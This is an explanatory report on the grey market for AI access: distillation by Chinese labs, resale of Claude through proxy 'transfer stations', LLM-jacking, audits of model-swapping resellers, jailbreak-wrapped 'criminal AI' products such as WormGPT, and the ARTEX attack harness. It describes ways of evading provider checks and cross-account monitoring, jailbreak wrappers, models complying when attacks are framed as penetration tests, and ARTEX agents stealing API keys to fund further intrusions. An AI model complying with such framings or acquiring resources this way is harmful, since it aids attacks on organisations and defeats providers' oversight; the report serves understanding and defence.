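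The White House memo seems to conflict with the advisory. In it, Kratsios wrote that models made by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can appear comparable on selected tests. Both statements could be true, since a company can build its strategy on a method that produces inferior copies. But if the copies are clearly inferior, distillation can't fully explain a Chinese model that performs as well as its supposed teacher.

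Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, thinks the memo described a situation that had ended a few months earlier, and cites the cybersecurity ability of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A student model can outperform its teacher because a developer can combine several teachers, keep only their best answers, and add training of its own. Lambert gives an example from Anthropic, where a smaller Sonnet model, helped by distillation from versions of the larger Opus, was for a time the company's best. The more often students outperform their teachers, the more credit belongs to the developers' own work.

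On this evidence, "core" is too strong as a general description. It may fit some independent companies with little computing power, especially MiniMax if Anthropic's count is right, but it fits DeepSeek poorly on the published numbers. Copying probably helped most of the six develop skills such as programming faster, where American models were ahead, and saved computing power for other work.

Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that being cut off from American models would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent developers, because large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data of their own. Even then, developers could still use other models as teachers. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company has absorbed a capability from an American model, the others can distil it from that company's model. Lambert's *How distillation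 is used today* says open-weight models have also become good enough to serve as teachers and may even be easier to distil from. Their developers publish the weights, so a student can train on the full list of probabilities, which an API keeps hidden.

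## How does the resale of access to closed models work?

The proxies that Anthropic and the White House linked to distillation also serve a much larger group of more ordinary customers. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that both misread the proxies as a tool that a few AI companies had designed for copying models. She describes a grey market that operates openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, and sells Claude in China for as little as a tenth of Anthropic's price. Her evidence shows how people organise the trade but gives little idea of its size.

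### From the account merchant to the customer

Anthropic doesn't sell to China. Anyone opening an account needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Since September 2025, the company has also refused to serve businesses that are more than half owned by companies from an unsupported country. In April 2026, it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. People in the resale supply chain work to meet or get around each of these requirements.

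The chain starts with account merchants, who register Anthropic accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. They rely on text-message services for foreign phone numbers, on card merchants for a way to pay overseas bills from inside China, and on engineers who study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse.

The selfie check is harder to pass. According to Qian, suppliers can use AI-generated documents and faces, or send agents to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit real people. The recruitment claim comes from her informal conversations and desk research, so it is less well supported than her account of the stations. There is a precedent in Worldcoin, which gives people a digital identity in return for an iris scan. Traders sold access based on scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. A criminal could later use a face collected for Claude to help open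 a bank account, leaving the recruit with the legal trouble.

The transfer station comes next. It consists of a server outside China that relays requests through the operator's accounts, and a payment page that accepts yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Much of the operator's work is upkeep, such as spreading requests across accounts and replacing accounts before Anthropic flags them.

Legitimate services such as OpenRouter also relay requests to many models, but they have agreements with the providers and charge standard rates. A transfer station operates without the providers' permission, and its customers don't know whose accounts they are using.

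Some customers are individual programmers, and others are companies that send internal work through a station. Some customers build the access into their own apps, and people who pay for such an app may never learn how its answers reached them. Secondary resellers buy access wholesale and sell it in small portions on Taobao.

The stations also break Chinese rules, which require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Small stations usually escape punishment, and Qian thinks the Chinese government has little interest in cutting its developers off from American models. The risk of punishment increases with the size of the business, so operators have a reason to stay small.

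### Why a ban leaves the chain intact

If Anthropic identifies a station with 200 accounts in its pool and closes them all, the operator can buy more, because its suppliers have lost nothing. Customers can switch to another station the same day, using public lists that rank stations by price and reliability.

To do lasting damage to the resale market, a provider would have to disrupt several trades in several countries at once. The trades in phone numbers and false identities also serve spammers, loan fraudsters and card thieves, so they would survive even if demand for Claude in China disappeared.

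Stations also make misuse harder to detect, because a single account may carry requests from many customers and one customer's requests may go through many accounts. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across accounts, once exposed a network producing spam for search engines. Qian warns that a patient attacker could exploit this mixing by dividing a harmful project among proxy accounts so that each request looked innocent, but she gives no example of anyone doing so.

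### How a token can sell for a tenth of its price

Resellers commonly charge one yuan for tokens that Anthropic lists at one dollar. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%, within the 70% to 90% range that Qian reports. Chinese developers explain such prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning the operator earns money from the same customer in three ways.

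#### Cheap supply

The first source of income is the difference between what the operator pays for access and what the customer pays. Merchants can open many accounts to collect the $5 of free credit Anthropic gives each one, buy other people's unused quota, or exploit discounts meant for companies and universities. An operator can also divide a $200 monthly subscription among several customers. This works because a heavily used subscription costs far less per token than the API.

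These tactics don't all support the same discount. A reseller charging 10% of list price earns 50 cents from a $5 credit, which has to cover the phone number and the account's other costs. At the same rate, a $200 subscription breaks even only if customers use at least $2,000 worth of tokens at list price. Qian doesn't report how much usage a subscription yields, so it is unclear how often sharing one covers the deepest discounts.

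Other companies give away much larger credits. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes Poison Claude, a service that sells cheap access to Anthropic's models by hoarding $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud business. A configuration error by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. If each used $100 of tokens a month, the operators would need about 900 new credits every month, which explains why sellers automate account creation. Another seller told customers that it relied on start-up credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic.

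Kirk is a director at Okta, which sells identity-checking and login security software, and his article recommends Okta's products. Okta therefore profits when companies worry about fake accounts, but it also encounters many of these accounts. At one AI video company that offered free trials, it recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from only 251 internet addresses, or over 400 per address.

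Some programmers get free access without collecting credits, with software that turns a free chatbot into an API. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that do this with 64 services. One turned the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a coding assistant. The four most common targets were the web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT, so the practice affects Chinese companies as well as American ones. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could find, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved.

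Of these projects, 93% date from 2026, which suggests very fast growth, although older projects may have disappeared before the researchers searched. On 19% of the routes to a model, the software could choose or rotate among several accounts, which lets a user draw on several free allowances. Hou and colleagues counted software rather than sales, and some projects may serve only the person who installed them.

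Some of the supply comes from accounts paid for with stolen or fraudulent credit cards. These cost the operator almost nothing, so the operator could offer almost any discount. Qian says their share of the supply is hard to verify, but she thinks the card thieves and the account merchants probably share some equipment and staff.

#### Cheating the customer

The second source of income is substituting a cheaper model. A customer who asks for Opus might get an answer from Anthropic's smaller Sonnet or Haiku, or from a Chinese open-weight model, labeled as Opus. Chinese users who suspect this say the model has been "dumbed down". They may notice the substitution only on hard tasks.

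Customers may also pay for more full-price tokens than they need. Providers normally charge much less for text they have recently processed and kept in a temporary store called a cache. When a station moves a conversation to a different account, the cached text is lost and the customer pays full price again. Qian says outsiders can't easily tell this side effect from deliberate overcharging.

#### Selling the logs

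The third possible source of income is the record of customers' prompts and the model's replies, all of which pass through the station's server. The logs of a coding assistant can include long chains of reasoning, parts of a company's software, and solutions that a programmer has checked. A developer training its own model would find such logs useful, and a fraudster or blackmailer might too.

Several Chinese developers claim that resellers offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their real profit by selling the logs. Qian treats systematic sales of logs as unverified, but points to datasets of Claude's reasoning that circulate on Hugging Face with no clear source. These datasets show that people share such material, but anyone with a Claude account could have produced it.

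Elsewhere in the article she is less careful and writes that data from transfer stations "demonstrably enters downstream markets". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* dropped the qualification and reported as fact that logs are resold as AI training data. Neither article identifies a buyer or a transaction.

Stolen cards and free credits can also make access very cheap, so an operator doesn't necessarily need to sell logs to charge 5% or 10% of list price, though Qian argues that it does. Customers have good reason to be suspicious of an extremely low price, but they can't tell from the price alone which kind of cheating or theft makes it possible.

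### Stolen accounts, keys and servers

The provider bears most of the cost of free credits and shared subscriptions, but in LLM-jacking the owner of the stolen account or computer gets the bill. Kirk reports that in April 2026 a software architect found a $25,000 charge on his AI bill for usage he had not authorised. Another organisation had accrued nearly $1 million in charges before it discovered the fraud.

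A thief can enter an account without a password or a second login check by stealing a working session token, a small file that the website stores in the browser after login to keep the person logged in (unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes). Malicious programs called infostealers, sometimes disguised as video games, copy these files along with any API keys they find.

Okta examined 7 gigabytes of such stolen data released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The company found thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI providers, and dozens of working API keys.

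The number of tokens overstates the number of available AI accounts. Google, Microsoft and Amazon use the same login for many services, so a token for one of them may belong to someone who only reads email. In *Signing in without actually signing in*, Okta's analysts counted the tokens that had not reached their expiry date, but a provider may cancel a token earlier, for example when the owner logs out. The study is good evidence that criminals can easily obtain AI logins, but it covers only one collection of stolen data and doesn't show how many buyers used the logins.

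Sellers run this trade much like an ordinary shop, with round-the-clock customer support, money-back guarantees and bulk discounts, according to Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*. The article also mentions Poison Claude in its account of stolen logins, although Okta describes that service as running on free credits. The mix-up matters because Amazon loses some computing time when free credits are used up, whereas a stolen login can leave its owner with a huge bill.

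Google has found even larger discounts. John Hultquist, chief analyst of its Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that sellers were offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off, according to a summary on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. That discount would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promised to replace an account for free if the provider blocked it, which suggests that they expected bans and had plenty of spare accounts. Hultquist said LLM-jacking had grown considerably that year, but the summary gives no figures.

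At such discounts, the victim loses far more than the thief earns. If a thief resold all $25,000 of the architect's usage at a 90% discount, the thief would earn $2,500, and the victim would lose ten times as much. At a 97% discount, the thief would earn $750, and the victim would lose about 33 times as much. Adding up victims' bills would greatly overstate what criminals earn. There is no public evidence that anyone resold the architect's usage, and the thief may have used it instead.

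Other attackers look for AI systems left unprotected on the internet. The security company Pillar traced one campaign to a person using the alias Hecker, who resold access to such systems. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. A session is an attempt to find or use an exposed system, so the figure isn't a count of victims or sales.

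Thieves sometimes use the stolen access for further attacks. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes how a security company's researchers set up decoy AI servers and caught three operators taking them over between March and May 2026. Two of the three were using the decoys to run automated hacking tools, though three cases are too few to indicate how common this is.

Criminals and state-linked groups also break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there, leaving the victim to pay for the computing. Hultquist told the Financial Times that one such case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. Google's September threat report describes similar suspected activity by UNC6508, an alleged China-linked group that is possibly the same one. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, UNC6508 was running open-weight models,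 so it would have gained expensive hardware and freedom from monitoring, but not a closed model's capabilities.

CrowdStrike has also reported attackers running up victims' AI bills, which it calls cost harvesting. According to Business Standard (2026), this was the most common technique for harming AI systems that the company had seen over the past year, though the ranking doesn't show how many cases there were. CrowdStrike defines cost harvesting as deliberately causing financial damage, so its cases may include attackers who never resold access.

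### Testing what resellers deliver

How much capability spreads through resale depends on what resellers deliver. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026), from the CISPA research centre in Germany, is the most detailed early test of what they deliver. It uses the term "shadow APIs" for services that resell access in restricted regions without disclosing how they get it.

The researchers started with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and searched the published code for resellers' addresses. Of 92 papers whose code called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. By tracing the addresses to other code, the researchers identified 17 services in 187 papers. They could not find a transparent, verifiable operator for 15 of these services, and four of the 17 had closed before they finished writing. The resale market therefore serves scientists too,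 and some published results may come from a different model than the one named in the paper.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested only three of the 17 services in depth, labelled A, E and H. They bought access to eight models from each, 24 products in all, and compared them with the official versions. Qian and Tom's Hardware both mistakenly say that the researchers audited 17 services.

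#### The drop from 83.82% to 37.00%

The researchers first gave the official and resold models the same exams in competition mathematics, graduate-level science, medicine and law. On the mathematics and science tests, average accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points at A, 6 at H and under 3 at E. Some individual losses were much larger. At A, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower in mathematics than it did through Google.

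The most widely quoted result comes from the medical exam, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the three resellers. Other models did much better on the same exam. For example, the resold and official versions of GPT-5-mini were both right or both wrong on 92% to 95% of questions.

The researchers' own identity test contradicts Qian, who uses the Gemini result as evidence of model swapping. Their fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers to a set of questions with those of about 60 known models, identified the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash as genuine at all three services. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have served the real model but reduced or turned off its reasoning to save money.

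That explanation also has a problem. Less reasoning should hurt a model badly in competition mathematics, but a separate statistical test detected no difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash's mathematics answers at any of the three services. That test can miss real differences, so it doesn't rule the explanation out. The three services also scored almost identically on the medical exam, which suggests a common cause. That cause is unknown, but the services might share a supplier, or their software might have altered the exam's requests in the same way.

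#### What the fingerprints show

The fingerprinting tool matched 11 of the 24 products to a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but gave answers unusually far from the official ones.

| Model on sale | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As sold |
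| GPT-5-mini | As sold, but distant | As sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | As sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | As sold, but distant | As sold | As sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As sold | As sold | As sold |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek version | As sold, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one being sold. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who had paid for GPT-5-mini. The reseller may have used whatever access it had, or the tool may have confused two related models. In the other seven mismatches, the closest match was a weaker or older model, as one would expect from cheating.

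Some of those mismatches are puzzling. At services A and E, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. But its mathematics scores were only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5's, and such a small model should do far worse. Perhaps these services sent some requests to the real GPT-5 and others elsewhere. The tool was right 96% of the time on services the researchers had set up themselves, so error alone probably doesn't explain all the mismatches.

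The researchers also tried to get harmful answers using several known methods of bypassing safeguards. Resold models sometimes gave more harmful answers than the official ones and sometimes fewer, so buyers can't count on weaker refusals. With one method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resold versions scored about 0.67.

#### Newer tests with newer models

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 resellers offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose questions that the official models answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. A low score is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how much worse the service would be at everyday work.

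In the first round, seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it suggests a link between price and quality but doesn't firmly establish one. Zhang and colleagues had found that price didn't predict lost accuracy, but they had only 24 products, most priced fairly close to the official rate.

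Among the worst results, one reseller's Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official version got all of them right. But Wu and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in 22 of the 36 combinations of reseller and model, including some from cheap resellers. A buyer who shops around may therefore get close to the full capability of a frontier model.

When the researchers repeated 35 of the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven results changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse. GPT-6 Astra had passed the first round at one reseller that charged the official price. In the second round, some of its answers placed events of 2025 and early 2026 in the future, while other answers to the same questions were correct. The reseller may have begun sending some requests to an older model, although the researchers could not see which model had replied.

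The researchers also checked how many tokens the resellers billed for. For one short question, OpenAI counted 36 input tokens, while three resellers each counted about 4,400. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens for identical requests to at least one model. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, where the customer had paid for the extra tokens. An extra 4,400 tokens could cancel the discount on a short question but would add little to the cost of a 100,000-token request. The resellers may have added hidden instructions to each request or reported false numbers.

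The same study checked 3,332 model responses for malicious additions, such as harmful commands hidden in code, and confirmed none. Each test was a single harmless request, so the study could have missed an attack that begins only when a customer sends passwords or has a longer conversation.

Neither study tested the cheapest part of the market. The CISPA team didn't buy Claude and mostly paid between 57% and 109% of official prices. Wu and colleagues included only resellers with an English website that accepted credit cards or PayPal, which excludes many Chinese transfer stations. Resellers charging 10% of the official price have the strongest incentive to substitute a cheaper model, so their buyers may get less than these tests suggest.

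Better tests can catch crude model substitution. *KBF* (2026), which uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services. But a reseller can replace only some of the answers, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls routing dilution.

Dilution is much harder to detect, especially when the two models are related. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a cheaper OpenAI model called Luna replaced Astra in a quarter of the answers, and their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. Even when Luna supplied half of the answers, the test missed it in more than a fifth of the trials. A customer of such a reseller would still get the frontier model for much of the work, and could repeat a difficult request until a good answer came back.

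## What do criminals get when they buy malicious AI?

Customers of transfer stations want a well-known model and hope they are getting it. On criminal forums, sellers also advertise products with names like WormGPT and FraudGPT, which supposedly have no restrictions and will write malware or fraudulent emails on request. Researchers who bought or examined these products mostly found a familiar public model under a new name. In some cases they paid and received nothing.

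### From 13,353 listings to 14 products

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), short for "malicious LLM applications", was the first systematic study of this trade. The team, from Indiana University Bloomington, used 145 search terms related to language models to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. The listings ran from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to 12 October 2023. GPT-4 picked out likely candidates and the researchers checked them by hand, which left 25 listings, fewer than one in 500, for 14 products. A single vendor had posted 11 of the 25 listings.

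The researchers obtained nine of the products by asking each seller for a free copy and paying if they had to. Some came as source code, which showed what model the program called. For products that ran on a website, the researchers checked the traffic between the site and the browser for clues.

| Product | Advertised price | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT, MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens each | Jailbreak prompts |
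| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with jailbreak prompts |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003, according to its own chat page |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Signs of GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Signs of an open-weight model, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored |
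| WormGPT | €109 a month | Paid, received nothing |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Paid, received nothing |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Paid, received nothing |
| DarkBERT | $90 a month | The seller grew suspicious and refused |
| DarkBARD | $80 a month | No copy obtained |

The sellers had built very little AI of their own. Four of the nine products sent customers' requests to OpenAI, and two more probably did. CodeGPT and MakerGPT were just jailbreak prompts for use with another company's model. When OpenAI retired its Davinci models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working.

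To test quality, the team gave each product 31 requests, three times each. The requests came from the sellers' advertisements and were for malicious code, phishing emails (which trick people into giving up passwords or money) and fake web pages. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT were good at producing code that compiled and got past VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many virus scanners. WolfGPT wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter. Most products did badly at fake websites, though EscapeGPT made some that worked.

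Criminals could therefore get usable text and code from some of these products in 2023. The scores are weaker evidence of danger, because a new program can compile and evade scanners without doing much harm to its target.

Lin and colleagues also found 198 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public chatbot-sharing sites, that would produce malicious material. That is 14 times the number of commercial products. The ones on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. But the team selected candidates with a filter for unsuitable content, and counted a chatbot as malicious if one of its three answers to a harmful request was usable. Many users may have wanted a chatbot with few rules rather than help with crime.

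### What WormGPT earned

According to Lin and colleagues, WormGPT took in $28,325 from 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They counted payments to one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that its seller used.

The dollar figure looks wrong. The study records receipts of 0.241 bitcoin, valued at $26,783, and 2.41 ether (Ethereum's currency), valued at $1,542. Bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 in those weeks, so a quarter of one could not have been worth almost $27,000. The two amounts look like the price of one whole bitcoin and one whole ether. Multiplying them by what the seller received gives a much smaller total:

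0.2414 × $26,783 ≈ $6,466

2.4116 × $1,542 ≈ $3,719

Total ≈ $10,185

That averages about $121 for each of the 84 payments, very close to the advertised price of €109 a month. WormGPT therefore probably earned about $10,000, a little over a third of the published figure. Some of that money came from people who got nothing, since other buyers on the forums described the same experience as the researchers. The seller later closed the project and blamed media attention.

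The study's price comparison also makes these products look like better value than they were. Lin and colleagues note that a worm called Charybdis cost $399, twice as much as the most expensive AI product. But the worm was finished software, and two months of BLACKHATGPT would have cost $398.

### Wrappers, downloads, custom models and frauds

The most common product among those the team could examine was a wrapper, a website or program that passes requests to a commercial model, sometimes with hidden instructions that get around its refusals. One documented example, XXXGPT, added jailbreak prompts to GPT-3.5. The buyer pays for convenience and for a jailbreak that may stop working once the model's developer notices it. The developer can also close the seller's account.

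Other sellers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, and no developer can switch these models off. FreedomGPT called its uncensored model Liberty, but the download link led to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an altered version of Meta's Llama 2 that anyone could get for free. FreedomGPT charged ten cents a message, which may be reasonable for customers without the hardware or skill to run the model themselves.

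None of the 14 products has been verified to use a model trained specially for crime. WormGPT is the best candidate, because its seller reportedly said he had trained GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on material about malware. Lin and colleagues list it among the products that involved extra training, but they never obtained a copy. Even if the seller was telling the truth, he adapted a free model rather than training one from scratch, which would have cost far more than WormGPT ever earned.

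DarkBERT's seller took the name of a real model that South Korean researchers had trained on dark web pages. That model was designed to analyse text, so it would be poor at writing phishing emails.

The remaining category is scams that defraud the buyer, such as WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. Victims can hardly go to the police. WormGPT may have been genuine for some customers and a scam for others, so the same name can belong in two categories.

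Buyers know about this risk. Researchers at the security company Sophos read several criminal forums in 2023 and again for a report in January 2025. Both times they found many users who doubted the value of AI tools, and in 2023 some called particular products scams. The researchers saw only what people chose to post, and satisfied customers may have posted less.

### WormGPT's successors and Xanthorox

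Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original shut down. In June 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, described two newer products offered under that name on Telegram. Cato's researchers got the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions and concluded that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral that anyone could download. The Grok product was a wrapper, while the seller of the Mixtral product may have trained the model further.

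Xanthorox seemed more ambitious, because its sellers advertised a custom set of AI tools for attackers. In February 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that it relied on free software and public models, including Gemini. Google is well placed to recognise the use of Gemini, which runs on Google's servers. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* names two of the free programs, Crush and HexStrike AI, which connects a language model to more than 150 security tools.

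The report also described thieves stealing API keys to supply this kind of service. They took some of the keys from users of One API and New API, programs for managing access to many models that are often used in countries that censor AI. A buyer of "criminal AI" may be paying for LLM-jacking with an extra layer of software.

The security company Trellix found a more recent advertisement on DarkForums, a criminal forum. A seller called Shadowx007 was offering APEX AI, which supposedly takes a target's address and plans an attack as good as a state's. The seller described it as uncensored and self-hosted, meaning it runs on the operator's own machines. An open-weight model would be enough for that. But an advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and Xanthorox's sellers had also claimed to have built something special.

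### Could a buyer recognise stolen weights?

None of these products is known to have run on weights stolen from a closed frontier model. Every model that researchers identified was one anyone could rent or download. This doesn't rule out that stolen weights were sold elsewhere. Lin and colleagues looked for services rather than stolen files, and their listings end in October 2023. A thief with a frontier model to sell would also have good reason to avoid forums and approach a few wealthy buyers privately.

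Any public offer would need strong proof, since there is still no confirmed theft of a complete closed frontier model. The buyer would have to see the model working on a machine with no outside connection, because otherwise a seller with an ordinary account could pass difficult test questions to the real model and return its answers. A small piece of the model file would prove little, because its numbers would look much the same whichever model they came from.

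Few criminals would have a use for a model's weights, since a cheap account with an AI provider is enough for most fraud. A stolen frontier model would appeal most to a gang that wanted help with difficult break-ins and expected a provider to refuse to help or report the gang.

### ARTEX, an attack tool without a model

ARTEX, the best-known attack tool of late 2026, contains no AI model. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, technology companies and others. The FBI said the program let people "with minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

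ARTEX was published as a free tool for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* calls it a harness, meaning software that surrounds a language model and gives it tools. The operator types a goal and supplies access to a model, which ARTEX uses to break the goal into smaller objectives that it can check. "Planner" agents choose the next steps, and "worker" agents carry them out with ordinary hacking tools. Each discovery goes into a shared record that the planners use to make their next choices.

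This loop makes the attacks fast. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human attacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. It is also noisy because, by default, it doesn't try to hide its rapid attempts and retries.

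#### Who made it

The FBI identified ARTEX's author only as "Autumn-27", the name on the GitHub account that released the tool in July. Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker* reports that The Wall Street Journal named him as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. He has denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool, which he said was only for authorised testing.

In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed to own ARTEX and began selling a version called ARTEX Pro. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) says the company described ARTEX as a personal project one of its engineers started. That would reconcile the two accounts, but Freedom Bunker is a weak source. Microsoft doesn't link ThreatBook to the attacks, and none of these sources presents evidence that the Chinese government commissioned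 the program.

ARTEX won a competition of about 150 teams held by the Chinese technology company Baidu on 3 September. Attacks on South Korean banks followed at the end of the month. Its developer took the code down on 8 October, but by then other people had copied it widely. The security company Infrawatch later counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

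#### Which models it runs on

Operators can connect ARTEX to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok, Kimi and other models. The FBI said that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX systems, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. That means the models do little to stop an attacker who says the break-in is an authorised test.

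The program uses so much text that the price of tokens would matter to a criminal attacking hundreds of organisations, most of which yield nothing. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planners had used about 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion. At $3 per million, which Anthropic has charged for Claude Sonnet, those tokens would cost $4,200 before any discount for repeated text, compared with $140 at 10 cents per million.

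The FBI's statement is the best official evidence, but its summary gives no count of the systems examined. Investigators can most easily inspect systems that attackers leave open to the internet, and more careful attackers may prefer other models.

#### What it achieved

Criminals have used ARTEX successfully. A Chinese-speaking attacker used it against South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker was after money. South Korean police also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly carried out with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The arrests don't establish guilt, and iAfrica gives few details.

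IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that attackers tried to enter more than 2,250 organisations in an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells backup software. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they did enter, or about 7%. Several news reports gave the larger number as the number of organisations the attack gave access to.

The count of ARTEX installations is just as easy to misread, because the more than 1,600 internet-exposed control panels the FBI cited include those of legitimate testers. The firm Censys found other common attack tools on about 10% of the 1,465 machines in an earlier count, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*. That share doesn't measure criminal use either, because testers and criminals use many of the same tools.

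State hackers have also adopted ARTEX. CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, mainly with DeepSeek. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company confirmed further activity inside nine of them and later told CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, a broader count that included likely intrusions. Despite having a state's resources, the group apparently found a free program and a cheap model good enough for work on this scale.

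### Where most of the capability comes from

Criminals do well with mainstream models even without ARTEX. In early 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within six weeks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, judged the attacker unsophisticated. The victims had left the devices' control pages open to the internet with weak passwords, so the AI mainly helped the attacker exploit simple mistakes in many places.

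Anthropic described a similar case in 2025. One person used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, work out how much each could pay, and write ransom demands ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000, according to Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree*. The lowest demand was seven times what WormGPT probably earned in total.

According to Freedom Bunker, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that AI attacks were all coming from Chinese models. Anthropic's case contradicts this claim. The attacker in the South Korean bank case also left behind Claude Code session records, which show that he asked Claude where people usually sell stolen Korean data.

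Some attackers steal access to AI models instead of buying it. Amazon's decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents hunting for API keys between 3 October and 5 November. The agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which funded more AI use, including the search for more keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that the targets in the agents' records may not all have been breached. Amazon learned of the results largely from the agents' own notes and couldn't verify them on other companies' systems.

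On this evidence, criminals get most of their AI capability from general-purpose models that anyone can rent or download. Products sold as "criminal AI" mostly repackage those models, and there is no verified case of criminals using a model custom-trained for crime or a stolen frontier model. Cheap Chinese models appear to be the main source for ARTEX users. In the other cases, attackers mostly used commercial services through their own accounts or stolen keys.

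It is harder to say which of those two sources matters more across all crime. Anthropic and Google can study the misuse of their own models because they hold the logs, but developers get no logs when someone runs a downloaded model on a private server. Published cases therefore probably understate the use of open-weight models.

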